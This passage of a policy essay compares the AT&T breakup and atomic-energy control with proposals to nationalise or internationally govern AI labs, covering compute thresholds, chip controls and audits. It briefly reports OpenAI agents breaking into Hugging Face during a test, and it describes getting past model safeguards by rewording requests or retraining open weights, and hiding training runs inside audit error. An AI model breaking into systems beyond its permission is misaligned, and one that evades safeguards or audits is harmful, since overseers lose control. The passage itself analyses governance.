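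AT&T's research budget grew from about $2 billion at the time of the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, and about a tenth of the Bell Labs budget still went to basic research. Watzinger and Schnitzer also count four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards for work at the laboratory between 1982 and 1990. The awards are weaker evidence than the budget figures because they can recognise earlier work. Robert Tarjan, for example, won the Turing Award for research on algorithms that he began before he joined Bell Labs.

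Their data end in 1990, and the steepest decline came later. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent Technologies, which took most of Bell Labs. Lucent's sales collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended after 2000. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and in 2008 Bell Labs gave up most of its basic physics research. Nokia has owned Bell Labs since 2016.

The 1984 breakup stopped Bell Labs from using local telephone bills to pay for research. It also contributed to the 1996 spin-off of Lucent. The regional companies were reluctant to buy switches from AT&T because they were about to compete with it in long distance, so the equipment business had better prospects on its own. But AT&T's managers chose to divide the company again, and Lucent's managers made the decisions that left it so exposed to the crash. IBM also cut back basic research in the early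 1990s, though no court had broken it up. The breakup probably made Bell Labs more vulnerable, but it does not explain the collapse by itself.

### Emergencies without a single manager

The Defense Department had warned that nobody would be in charge of a divided network. Before 1984, AT&T could respond to a flood or a military request by rerouting calls and sending crews across most of the country. Afterwards, setting up an urgent circuit from Washington to Texas might require two regional companies and a long-distance carrier.

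The government replaced AT&T's internal chain of command with joint bodies. In September 1982 President Reagan created the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, in which up to thirty heads of telephone, computer and defence companies would advise him on keeping communications working in a crisis. In January 1984, as the breakup took effect, the National Coordinating Center opened near Washington. Staff from competing companies worked there alongside officials. When a disaster cut lines or an agency needed a circuit quickly, they could find out which company had spare capacity and arrange the work with their own firms.

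The regional companies also set up a joint research organisation, Bellcore, which acted as the single contact point the decree required for emergencies. Later in the decade the FCC adopted a priority system that told carriers which circuits to install or repair first. Competitors could therefore cooperate in an emergency without a common owner, but they did so in a forum the government had created.

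It is difficult to say whether reliability suffered. The worst failure of the period happened within AT&T on January 15, 1990, when a software error spread through its long-distance switches and blocked about half of the calls on its network for nine hours. Having one company manage that network did not prevent the failure, and customers who knew how could place calls through MCI or Sprint. In the summer of 1991, faulty software from an outside supplier disrupted local service in Washington, Los Angeles and other cities. The more open equipment market may share some of the blame for those disruptions, though Western Electric's software had failed the year before.

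Carriers did not have to report major outages to the FCC until 1992, and in 1993 officials were still establishing a baseline for their new data on local service quality. Without comparable figures from before 1984, nobody can show whether the breakup made the network more or less reliable.

### The 1996 Act and the mergers

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the decree and was meant to bring competition to local service. It ended legal local monopolies and required the established companies to connect new rivals to their networks, lease them parts of those networks and sell them services at wholesale prices. In return, a regional company could offer long-distance service in its own territory, one state at a time, once the FCC agreed that the company had opened its local market.

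By May 2003 the FCC had approved the regional companies' applications to sell long-distance service in 41 states and the District of Columbia. In a sample of households, their share of long-distance customers rose from almost nothing in 1999 to 15.8 percent in 2002. By then the long-distance business was shrinking. The average household spent $83 a month on telecommunications, of which $12 went to long-distance companies and $35 to mobile companies.

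The regional companies had meanwhile begun to merge. Cheilik lists local rates for October 1998 under only five of the seven original groups, with SBC (formerly Southwestern Bell) operating in California and Bell Atlantic in New York.

| Regional company in 1984 | What happened to it | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Southwestern Bell | Became SBC, which bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name | AT&T |
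| Pacific Telesis | SBC bought it in 1997 | AT&T |
| Ameritech | SBC bought it in 1999 | AT&T |
| BellSouth | The renamed AT&T bought it in 2006 | AT&T |
| Bell Atlantic | Merged with GTE in 2000 to form Verizon | Verizon |
| NYNEX | Bell Atlantic bought it in 1997 | Verizon |
| US West | Qwest bought it in 2000, and CenturyLink bought Qwest in 2011 | CenturyLink |

Six of the seven regional Bell companies ended up in two companies, SBC and Verizon. SBC bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, and Verizon bought MCI in 2006, so each now owned local networks and one of the old long-distance rivals. The original AT&T had been in a weak position since 2004, when an appeals court struck down the rules that let it lease complete local service cheaply. It stopped seeking new residential customers that summer.

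The breakup appears to have had a real effect, although some people conclude from the later mergers that breaking up a company is pointless. The barrier between local and long-distance service lasted at least until the end of 1999, when the FCC began letting the regional companies back into long distance. This gave MCI and Sprint time to build national networks, and by 2005 customers could also make long-distance calls from mobile phones. The new AT&T was large, but it had neither a national monopoly nor Western Electric. The mergers still show that a breakup lasts only as long as the law prevents the companies from recombining.

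Others blame weak merger control, which is a fair criticism of the mergers between regional companies. Antitrust officials mostly ask whether two merging firms already compete, and these firms seemed to have little competition to lose because they served different territories. But neighbouring telephone companies were among the most likely entrants into each other's markets. The FCC evidently saw the problem, since it approved SBC's purchase of Ameritech only after SBC promised to compete in thirty markets outside its territory. Stricter merger control could have kept more regional companies independent, but it would not have kept local and long-distance service separate, because Congress had already allowed one company to sell both.

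### Was the breakup worth it?

People who call the breakup a success, including Kramer, point to AT&T's loss of market share, the new equipment makers and the growth in patents. Watzinger and Schnitzer are more cautious than their results might suggest. They warn in ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) that a breakup can have enormous costs and makes sense only if cheaper measures cannot achieve the same benefits.

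Crandall and Winston argue that the breakup was unnecessary because equal access would have been enough. They rely mainly on evidence from long-distance service, including Canada's experience. The price data strengthen their case, since most of the early fall in prices came from reductions in access charges, which the FCC controlled.

Their argument is weaker for equipment. Equal access governed how the local companies treated long-distance carriers, not whose switches they bought, so it cannot explain why Western Electric lost so many of its orders. A rule requiring competitive bidding, which the Justice Department had requested in 1949, might have had some of the same effect. But while AT&T still owned both the buyer and one of the bidders, regulators would have had to check whether it was choosing fairly.

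## Proposals to bring AI labs under public ownership

Some people now want the US government to own AI labs, as it owned atomic energy after 1946. By contrast, when a federal court broke up the Bell System, every part stayed in private hands. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" their companies.

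### Four things called nationalization

| Arrangement | Who would own the most capable models | What the government could decide |
|---|---|---|
| State-run project | The state, which would pay for new laboratories | What to build, and who may use it |
| Takeover | The state, after buying or seizing existing companies | Everything the companies' owners decide now |
| Shareholding | The state and private investors together | Whatever the votes and special rights attached to its shares allow |
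| Control of release and access | Private investors | Whether, when and to whom a company may offer a model |

Only a government takeover of the labs is nationalization in the strict sense. A state-run project is closest to the model of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, under which the Atomic Energy Commission inherited plants built with public money and hired companies to run them. But the Act also banned private production of fissionable material. Without a similar ban, a state-run AI project would compete with private labs.

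Control of release is more like the 1954 Act, which let companies own reactors but required them to get licences.

### The case for public ownership

Charles Jennings, who used to run an AI company, proposed a commission modeled on the Atomic Energy Commission in a 2023 Politico essay, which Portside reprinted as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*. He wanted the next president to take control of the most advanced models, which he compared to nuclear reactors, and give them to a "Humane AI Commission" run by experts.

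Jennings argued for public ownership by rejecting the alternatives. He thought a pause would mainly help China, and that leaving AI to the market would be "like Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse". He expected ordinary regulation to fail because Congress is slow and even engineers cannot explain how their models work. His point about engineers also counts against his own plan. A federal commission that owned a model could switch it off, but owning it would not help the commission understand the model or predict what it does.

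An essay quoted in Tanglao's *To whom does the world belong* (2024) attributes the appeal of Jennings's model to the state being "owner, not operator", which let it use companies' skills and still have the final say. The essay also says that the military held the finished bombs and Westinghouse ran nuclear power plants. This mixes the state monopoly of 1946 with the licensing that followed in 1954, so part of the arrangement the essay praises was not public ownership.

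In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted, rather than proposed, that the government would end up running a project to build advanced AI, because officials would not leave something so powerful to start-ups. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* counters that armies depend just as heavily on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, and that the government mostly buys these from private firms. Electricity is a poor comparison on danger, since a spy could copy an AI model but not a power grid. Explosives are a better comparison, because they are dangerous in themselves and private companies still make them.

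Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors decide that the companies will never make enough profit. They think this is quite likely, partly because the best models behave alike, which keeps prices low. Congress would then oversee the research laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the computing and charge users for it. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would move to civil service pay.

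They expect their plan to bring models without advertising, properly licensed training data and fewer duplicate training runs. They cite public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as examples. Their argument has little to do with the dangers of AI, so their plan resembles the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal electricity producer, more than the Atomic Energy Commission.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) bases his case entirely on danger. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. He attacks a draft bill from Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. This reading is unfair, because a threshold for banning a product does not make lesser harm legal.

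His complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Some researchers at the labs say AI may kill everyone, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are right or are helping to inflate share prices. Public ownership would let officials inspect the labs' work, but not necessarily anyone else. The Atomic Energy Commission withheld the results of its failed cooling tests even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

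The two cases for public ownership also lead to different institutions. Schneier and Sanders want public models to be open and transparent, but if Ackerman is right about the danger, a public owner would have to keep the most capable models secret.

### What a shareholding would control

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders released the text of a bill to tax AI companies and put the proceeds in a public fund, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The companies would pay the tax once, in shares, giving the public half of each company. An independent commission would manage the fund and could block decisions that hurt Americans (McNeal, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, 2026). The bill would apply to AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue and give the government voting shares and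 equal representation on their boards, according to Yang's Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn.

With half the votes, the government could block a decision, such as a release, but would need some private directors to agree before it could make one, such as ordering a lab to spend more on safety.

OpenAI has reportedly offered the government 5 percent of the company. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, describes a version in which each leading AI company would give the same share. An ordinary 5 percent stake would bring the government money but no control, because the other shareholders could outvote it on everything.

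The special rights attached to a government's stake in a company can matter more than the size of the stake. Adam Thierer (2026) of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cites U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A similar stake in an AI lab could let the government veto releases, though the government can also obtain that power without owning any of the lab.

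### How far the government has moved

In July 2025 Anthropic's Claude became the first frontier model on the military's classified networks. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". The government had never before applied that label to an American company, according to *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute. Military contractors had to certify that they did not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. In March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation.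 Anthropic still cannot win new Pentagon contracts, though it serves other agencies.

Fried sees the dispute as more about authority than ethics. A supplier that can withdraw its product in a crisis has a veto over military operations, and each supplier may set different limits. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to apply a label meant for firms with suspected ties to foreign adversaries.

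The problem could not have arisen in this form under the 1946 Act. The Bell System ran the Sandia weapons laboratory but did not own the bombs, so it could not set conditions on their use.

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on access to new models. Fried writes that it requires companies to give the government access before release, but the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes an order that rejects licensing and sets up a voluntary 30-day arrangement for officials to test models in confidence. Still, several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects them to take part.

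Ten days later, on June 12, the government went much further and used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, from two models it had released on June 9. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is a public version with those abilities restricted. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. They stayed off for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

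Officials said they knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards but published no evidence. Amazon's cloud business, which supplies computing to Anthropic, had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic replied that the weakness was limited and that other companies' models had similar ones. The Commerce Department lifted the order, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and give the government early access to future models. If so, early access that was voluntary on June 2 had become a condition of staying in business by the end of the month.

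OpenAI also changed its position. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* recounts that in March Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said "we control which models we deploy". Soon after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners while federal agencies tested it.

The Cairo Review predicts that this kind of control will grow in stages, from reporting and testing, to government permission for some releases, and then to classified work inside the labs. In its forecast, the labs come to resemble defence contractors, and the government takes them over outright only if those measures fail or a crisis occurs. The events of June fit this forecast and gave the government more influence over releases than a 5 percent shareholding would.

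Congress has not settled who should hold this power. In November, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that many members of the new Congress want strict rules but would have to overcome a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. For now, officials have to improvise control from export and procurement law. The 1946 Act at least established who would make decisions and who would oversee the decision-makers.

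### What a takeover would cost

The government already owned the atomic plants in 1946, whereas today's AI labs are private. Even the Genesis Mission, a federal programme begun in November 2025 to build an AI platform for science, uses technology companies' resources. A commentary in the South China Morning Post describes the state as having gone from "sovereign owner" in the 1940s to "mere tenant" now.

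The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, which usually means the market price. The AI labs' current valuations therefore give a rough estimate of what it would cost to take them over.

| What the government would buy | Basis for the estimate | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its valuation in a March 2026 funding round | $0.85 trillion |
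| OpenAI and Anthropic | About $1 trillion each, as investors discussed in June | $2 trillion |
| Every company covered by Senator Sanders's bill | Twice the $7 trillion estimated for a half share | $14 trillion |

The OpenAI figure comes from Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), which cites press reports. The $14 trillion figure is an upper limit and probably includes large companies that do much besides AI. Google DeepMind has no price of its own because it is part of Google.

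For comparison, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of national output a year, which an article in Lawfare equates to $100 billion today. Two trillion dollars would pay for twenty years of spending on that scale. Borrowing $2 trillion at 4 percent would cost the government $80 billion a year in interest.

These prices could change a lot. A funding round values the whole company at the price a few investors paid for new shares. A serious threat of nationalization would lower that price, though the owners would argue in court that the government should not profit from a fall it had caused. If a crash cut OpenAI's value by 90 percent, the company would cost about $85 billion. This is why Schneier and Sanders's plan is much cheaper than an immediate takeover.

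The government would also take on the labs' running costs. Fortune reported that the leading labs were losing tens of billions of dollars a year, and called a public stake in them "a bailout in a blazer". Anthropic, however, was on course for its first profitable quarter, and its revenue had reached an annual rate of nearly $47 billion by May.

The purchase also would not include everything the labs depend on. They rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and their employees can resign. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, they also have customers around the world. When Fable 5 became unavailable, a French government advisory council said that the "kill switch" it had been warning about had arrived. Foreign customers would probably trust a lab owned by the US government even less.

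A new state-run project would avoid the cost of buying the existing labs. With a budget of $100 billion a year, it could probably outspend any single lab. But it would have to hire staff from the existing labs while they were still operating, and if Congress banned those labs, their owners would demand compensation for that too.

### Objections to a government owner

Many people who distrust the companies distrust the government more. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, worries about nationalization under leaders such as Donald Trump, according to the essay that Tanglao quotes. Thierer fears that officials would influence what models tell people, and cites the FCC chairman, who threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war.

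But the government did not own those broadcasters or Anthropic. Officials can put heavy pressure on a private company, so keeping the labs private does not remove the danger. Anthropic could sue, however, while a government-owned laboratory could hardly have taken the Pentagon to court for refusing its terms.

Jennings proposes keeping the commission as far from politics as possible. Congress tried to do the same in the 1946 Act, but the 2025 presidential orders on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission show that such protection may not last.

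A government that owns labs also has to regulate them. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* warns that the labs' rivals could not trust the government to regulate impartially. When the Treasury controlled General Motors after the financial crisis, politicians lobbied over which dealerships and factories would close. Donald Kimball's *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026) adds that a government shareholder has a reason never to let the companies fail.

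Congress could make different agencies responsible for ownership and safety, as it did with atomic energy in 1974. This would help with inspections but would not remove the financial incentive to keep labs running. Supporters of Senator Sanders's bill expect the fund to pay everyone in the country about $1,000 a year, so a regulator who stopped a major lab might reduce every voter's income.

Some plans risk losing more talent than others. The Atomic Energy Commission avoided the problem by leaving scientists and engineers on the payrolls of companies and universities. Schneier and Sanders would move researchers to civil service pay and let the dissatisfied leave. American atomic scientists had no private atomic industry to join in 1946, but AI researchers could go to a remaining private lab, start a new one or move abroad.

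China's behaviour suggests this objection is serious. Its government has far more power over companies than Washington does, but The Cairo Review finds that it prefers to steer its AI firms through rules, public contracts and access to computing. A takeover might drive away the engineers it needs. In the United States, contracts with private operators would reduce this risk but would leave much of the knowledge in private hands.

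### Racing with China

Critics disagree about how public ownership would affect competition with China. Thierer thinks it would slow American AI because officials would choose among technical approaches instead of letting companies compete. In support, he cites the economist Alfred Kahn's observation that regulators come to identify with the firms they oversee. But Kahn was writing about regulated private companies, so Kahn's point counts against strict regulation as much as against public ownership.

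Others fear that public ownership would speed up the AI race with China, because the more closely the labs work with the American government, the more reason China has to treat them as part of a military programme and respond. The congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024 called for a programme for "racing to and acquiring" the most advanced systems.

Gibbons objects to that framing. She argues that the government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and that a crash programme uses up that time. She also points out that a nuclear weapon does its damage when a government launches it, whereas AI may do most of its damage after release, when people misuse it. A project modelled on the bomb would concentrate on getting the technology first and might neglect what happens once millions of people have it.

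In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that people tend to pick historical comparisons that end well, then take comfort in them without justifying the expectation that the present case will end the same way. The Manhattan Project succeeded, and the nuclear arms race that followed has not yet ended in nuclear war, but neither fact makes a second race safe.

Supporters of public ownership can reasonably argue that a single owner could slow AI development without first reaching an agreement among rivals, which antitrust law may forbid. But the owner would have to want to slow down, and the Atomic Energy Commission did not want to, even though it had no domestic rivals.

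A government can also slow companies down without owning them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this through regulation. It answers the objection that an American slowdown would give China an advantage by noting that Chinese companies learn from American ones, both by training on the output of American models and by stealing research. If American labs slowed down, there would be less to copy, which would reduce China's advantage, but only to the extent that its progress depends on copying.

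### A power to pause

In November 2026 AI Frontiers' *Instead of Nationalizing AI, Give the Government a Pause Button* proposed that the government use two narrower powers in place of ownership, taxes to spread the wealth and a legal right to halt AI to deal with catastrophic risks. This has the advantage of addressing separately two problems that the ownership proposals address together. Senator Sanders's bill, for example, would give the public both income and a veto through the same shares, so the government would lose income whenever it used the veto.

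The government showed in June that it can stop a model, when it used export controls aimed at foreigners, without public evidence, and two products became unavailable worldwide. A statute could specify what officials must prove, how long a pause may last and how a company can appeal. It could also allow milder steps, such as restricting one dangerous capability.

A power to pause releases would still be too narrow. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so blocking a product launch would not have prevented the attack. The law would also have to cover training and internal testing. Without inspectors or other reliable sources inside the labs, officials would learn about such an incident only after it happened.

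## International control of AI and the search for an equivalent of uranium

A law that let the American government pause AI development would not bind laboratories in China or anywhere else. The consultants who planned for atomic energy in 1946 faced the same limit, so they proposed an international owner. Their plan relied on three features of the bomb:

- nobody could make one without uranium, which they believed was scarce;
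- making the explosive material took large plants that a country would struggle to hide;
- a workable line separated dangerous activities from safe ones.

Atomic energy proved harder to control than the consultants hoped in 1946. Uranium was plentiful, the Soviet Union built a bomb in secret, and reactor fuel still had to be monitored. AI could therefore fall short of the consultants' ideal and still be as controllable as atomic energy proved to be.

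### Chips in place of uranium

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, and a few companies control the supply. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes a supply chain in which Nvidia dominates chip design and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines it can get from only one company, ASML. An inspector who could count the advanced chips leaving TSMC's factories would know roughly how many exist.

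Governments already use this concentration. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites American, Japanese and Dutch export controls that keep certain AI chips, and the equipment for making them, out of China.

Horowitz and Kahn compare such controls to a cartel, which works only while its members can withhold something that nobody else can get. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. They also expect Chinese companies to catch up in time, partly because the controls make it profitable to try. Uranium is different because it can't be manufactured, whereas a country without TSMC can build its own chip factories, even if that takes many years.

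Sastry and colleagues (2024), in a study that Hatz reviews, acknowledge that chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. The researchers still favour controlling chips because data and algorithms are not physical.

### What inspectors could see

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a big building, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. But from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) contrasts this with aircraft and enrichment plants, which inspectors can physically examine.

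Under the 1946 plan, an unauthorised uranium mine would have been a violation whatever its owner intended. A ban on private data centres would be just as clear, but it would also shut down ordinary cloud computing. If private data centres stayed legal, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing, and the 1946 consultants thought it was hopeless to judge how people used a lawful plant.

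In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that each company log every job its chips perform, measured in hours of chip time, and publish how much time went to each purpose. In their example, a company that is not slowing down spends 66 percent of its computing on making models more capable, while one that is slowing down spends 20 percent on this and 51 percent on serving customers.

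Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version could not verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with further measures. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing, the actual figure could be 26 percent when a company reports 20. That would be accurate enough to confirm a general slowdown, but it would rule out a secret training run only if such a run needed more computing than the error could hide.

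### A threshold that shrinks

The simplest AI equivalent of a ban on private mines is a limit on the size of a training run. For example, nobody could use more than 10^26 operations, the figure in the ATOMIC Act bill, without permission. Inspectors would not have to judge what the model was for. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation.

Anson Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks. Three families of Llama models, each trained by one method at several sizes, showed how much capability extra computing buys: 0.168 points for each unit of its natural logarithm. The best models were also improving by 0.297 points a year more than their extra computing explained. The amount of computing needed for a given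 capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The table applies this factor to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and that training lasts 30 days.

| When | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 96,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 16,000 |
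| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,700 |

After two years, a developer would need one thirty-sixth of the computing to train the same model. A treaty that kept its limit at 10^26 operations would not cover that training run, and Dean and Larsen's auditors might miss it too. If a company had 100,000 chips, a 6 percent error could hide 6,000. Training the model on those 6,000 chips would take about sixteen months today but about two weeks two years from now.

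The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues give a range from no decline to a fiftyfold decline a year, which is wide mostly because results differed so much among the three Llama families. Earlier progress was slower. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

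Small developers may also gain less than the table suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient.

Even so, a limit of 10^26 is already out of date, since Kaplan's December 2026 disclosure put most of that year's Claude models below it. According to a reply to backslashN's post, the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded it, so the limit might still apply to the most capable models.

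Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. If progress is sixfold a year, that tenfold cut would offset about fifteen months of it. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold again, and each cut would give them more developers to inspect.

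Another option is to limit capability directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A lab would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not capture what a model gains from later training, when it learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Inspectors would also need access to the model itself, which companies guard more closely than the number of chips they own.

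### What gets past a control on chips

Controls on chips work best before a model exists. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, anyone can copy it, and Sastry and colleagues see no direct nuclear parallel. Horowitz and Kahn argue that if slightly older open models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, governments will have much less reason to stockpile restricted chips.

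Stealing a model's parameters has the same effect as publishing them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Soviet spies stole atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium, whereas a thief who takes a model's parameters has the finished product. Ord (2022), another scholar in Hatz's review, expects that important ideas would leak from AI labs even under the level of security at Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind.

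A developer can also learn from a stronger model without stealing it, by training its own model on the stronger one's answers. This is called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that Chinese developers use it to build competing systems cheaply and with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Inspecting data centres would not stop distillation, since the developer may need only an ordinary customer account. The sixfold estimate also looks low for developers who use distillation, because Anson Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of it.

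Chips still matter after a model has spread, because people need them to run it. One user needs far fewer than the original developer did, but serving millions of people or running thousands of agents takes a great many. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a rival uses a copied model, even if they can't prevent copying.

### Separating safe models from dangerous ones

AI developers attempt something like denaturing reactor fuel when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests or when they block some of its answers.

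This is difficult because useful and harmful abilities overlap. Lewis Ho and colleagues note that AI systems that help discover drugs can also design dangerous chemicals. Similarly, a model that can find flaws in a program for its owner to fix can also find them for an attacker to use. Removing this ability would protect people from attackers but also deprive them of a means of defence.

Anthropic tried to separate the two uses by restricting the hacking abilities of Fable 5, one of the two models that the June export order took offline. Officials said they knew a way around the restrictions, though Anthropic called the weakness limited.

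Denaturing nuclear fuel was better protection than the safeguards on AI models. A country without a separation plant would probably have needed at least a year to undo it. A user may get around a model's safeguards just by rewording a request, and a developer can remove many of them from an open-weight model through further training.

Narrower rules may be more practical. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) favour arms control agreements on specific military uses of AI that both sides want to limit and can check. Hickey (2024) uses a treaty on intermediate-range missiles to argue that governments should make permitted and forbidden systems easier to tell apart. This could work for software built for one weapon, but someone can use a general model for both permitted and forbidden tasks in the same conversation.

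### Current proposals

Proposals for international control differ in how much they would centralise.

| Proposal | Who would own frontier models | What the international arrangement would do |
|---|---|---|
| Standards forum | Companies | Agree on safety standards and ways to report incidents |
| Inspectorate | Companies or governments | Check that developers follow the standards |
| Licensing and chip controls | Companies in member countries | Restrict large training runs, and deny chips to countries that stay out |
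| Joint ownership | An international body | Build or hold the most capable models itself |

OpenAI has made several proposals for an international forum on AI. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, suggested a US-led body with China as a member. He said it could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that governments could create it by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with similar institutes abroad. According to Claims Journal, White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject global governance of AI.

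OpenAI's later proposals varied in strength. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development. In July, Altman described a forum that would offer AI to countries and companies that followed its rules. By September, the company was recommending shared measurements and common ways to track and report incidents, according to *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026). Shared measurements are easier to agree on than a slowdown, but they would not stop anyone from continuing frontier development.

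An inspectorate would go further. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear activities that countries own and run themselves, the arrangement the 1946 consultants rejected. It has lasted almost seventy years, so their view that inspection could not work without international ownership was too pessimistic. But it did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building up their arsenals. Scholars in Hatz's review who doubt an "IAEA for AI" cite the agency's trouble with enforcement, the speed at which AI changes and the lack of agreement about its risks.

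O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes that member countries regulate frontier AI domestically, share its benefits with one another, and withhold chips and other essential inputs from countries that stay out. This would give outsiders a reason to join, but only while the members control the supply of chips.

The AI plans closest to the 1946 proposals for atomic energy involve international ownership. Lewis Ho and colleagues describe a public-private partnership that would develop or distribute advanced AI, and they list the proposed Atomic Development Authority as a comparison. The partnership's main purpose would be to widen access, so private labs could keep operating alongside it. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) explicitly revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control, while acknowledging that it would require countries to give up much of their sovereignty and has no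 modern precedent. They also propose an extended version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. It would allow a limited number of countries to have advanced AI, set rules for its use, and require those countries to share its benefits.

Joint ownership of AI would be harder to arrange than joint ownership of atomic energy looked in 1946, when the American government owned the plants it was offering to share. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) argues that the most important divide in AI may be between governments and companies, not between countries. By 2022, companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked. The United States would therefore have to buy the labs, seize them, or force them to take part before it could offer them to an international body.

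### The case against the analogy

Horowitz and Kahn reject nuclear models for AI altogether. They object that AI has no equivalent to uranium and has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI could be useful in almost every industry, so restricting it would sacrifice more benefits. This objection about civilian uses is strong against controlling all AI but weaker against licensing a few dozen of the largest training runs.

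Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the value of AI is a matter of degree. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, but a slightly better AI model gives only a slight advantage. This difference could make an AI agreement easier to verify, because if a small violation brings a small gain, inspectors can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable for plutonium. The argument fails if some level of AI gives its first owner a lasting lead, a possibility that they accept but consider unproven.

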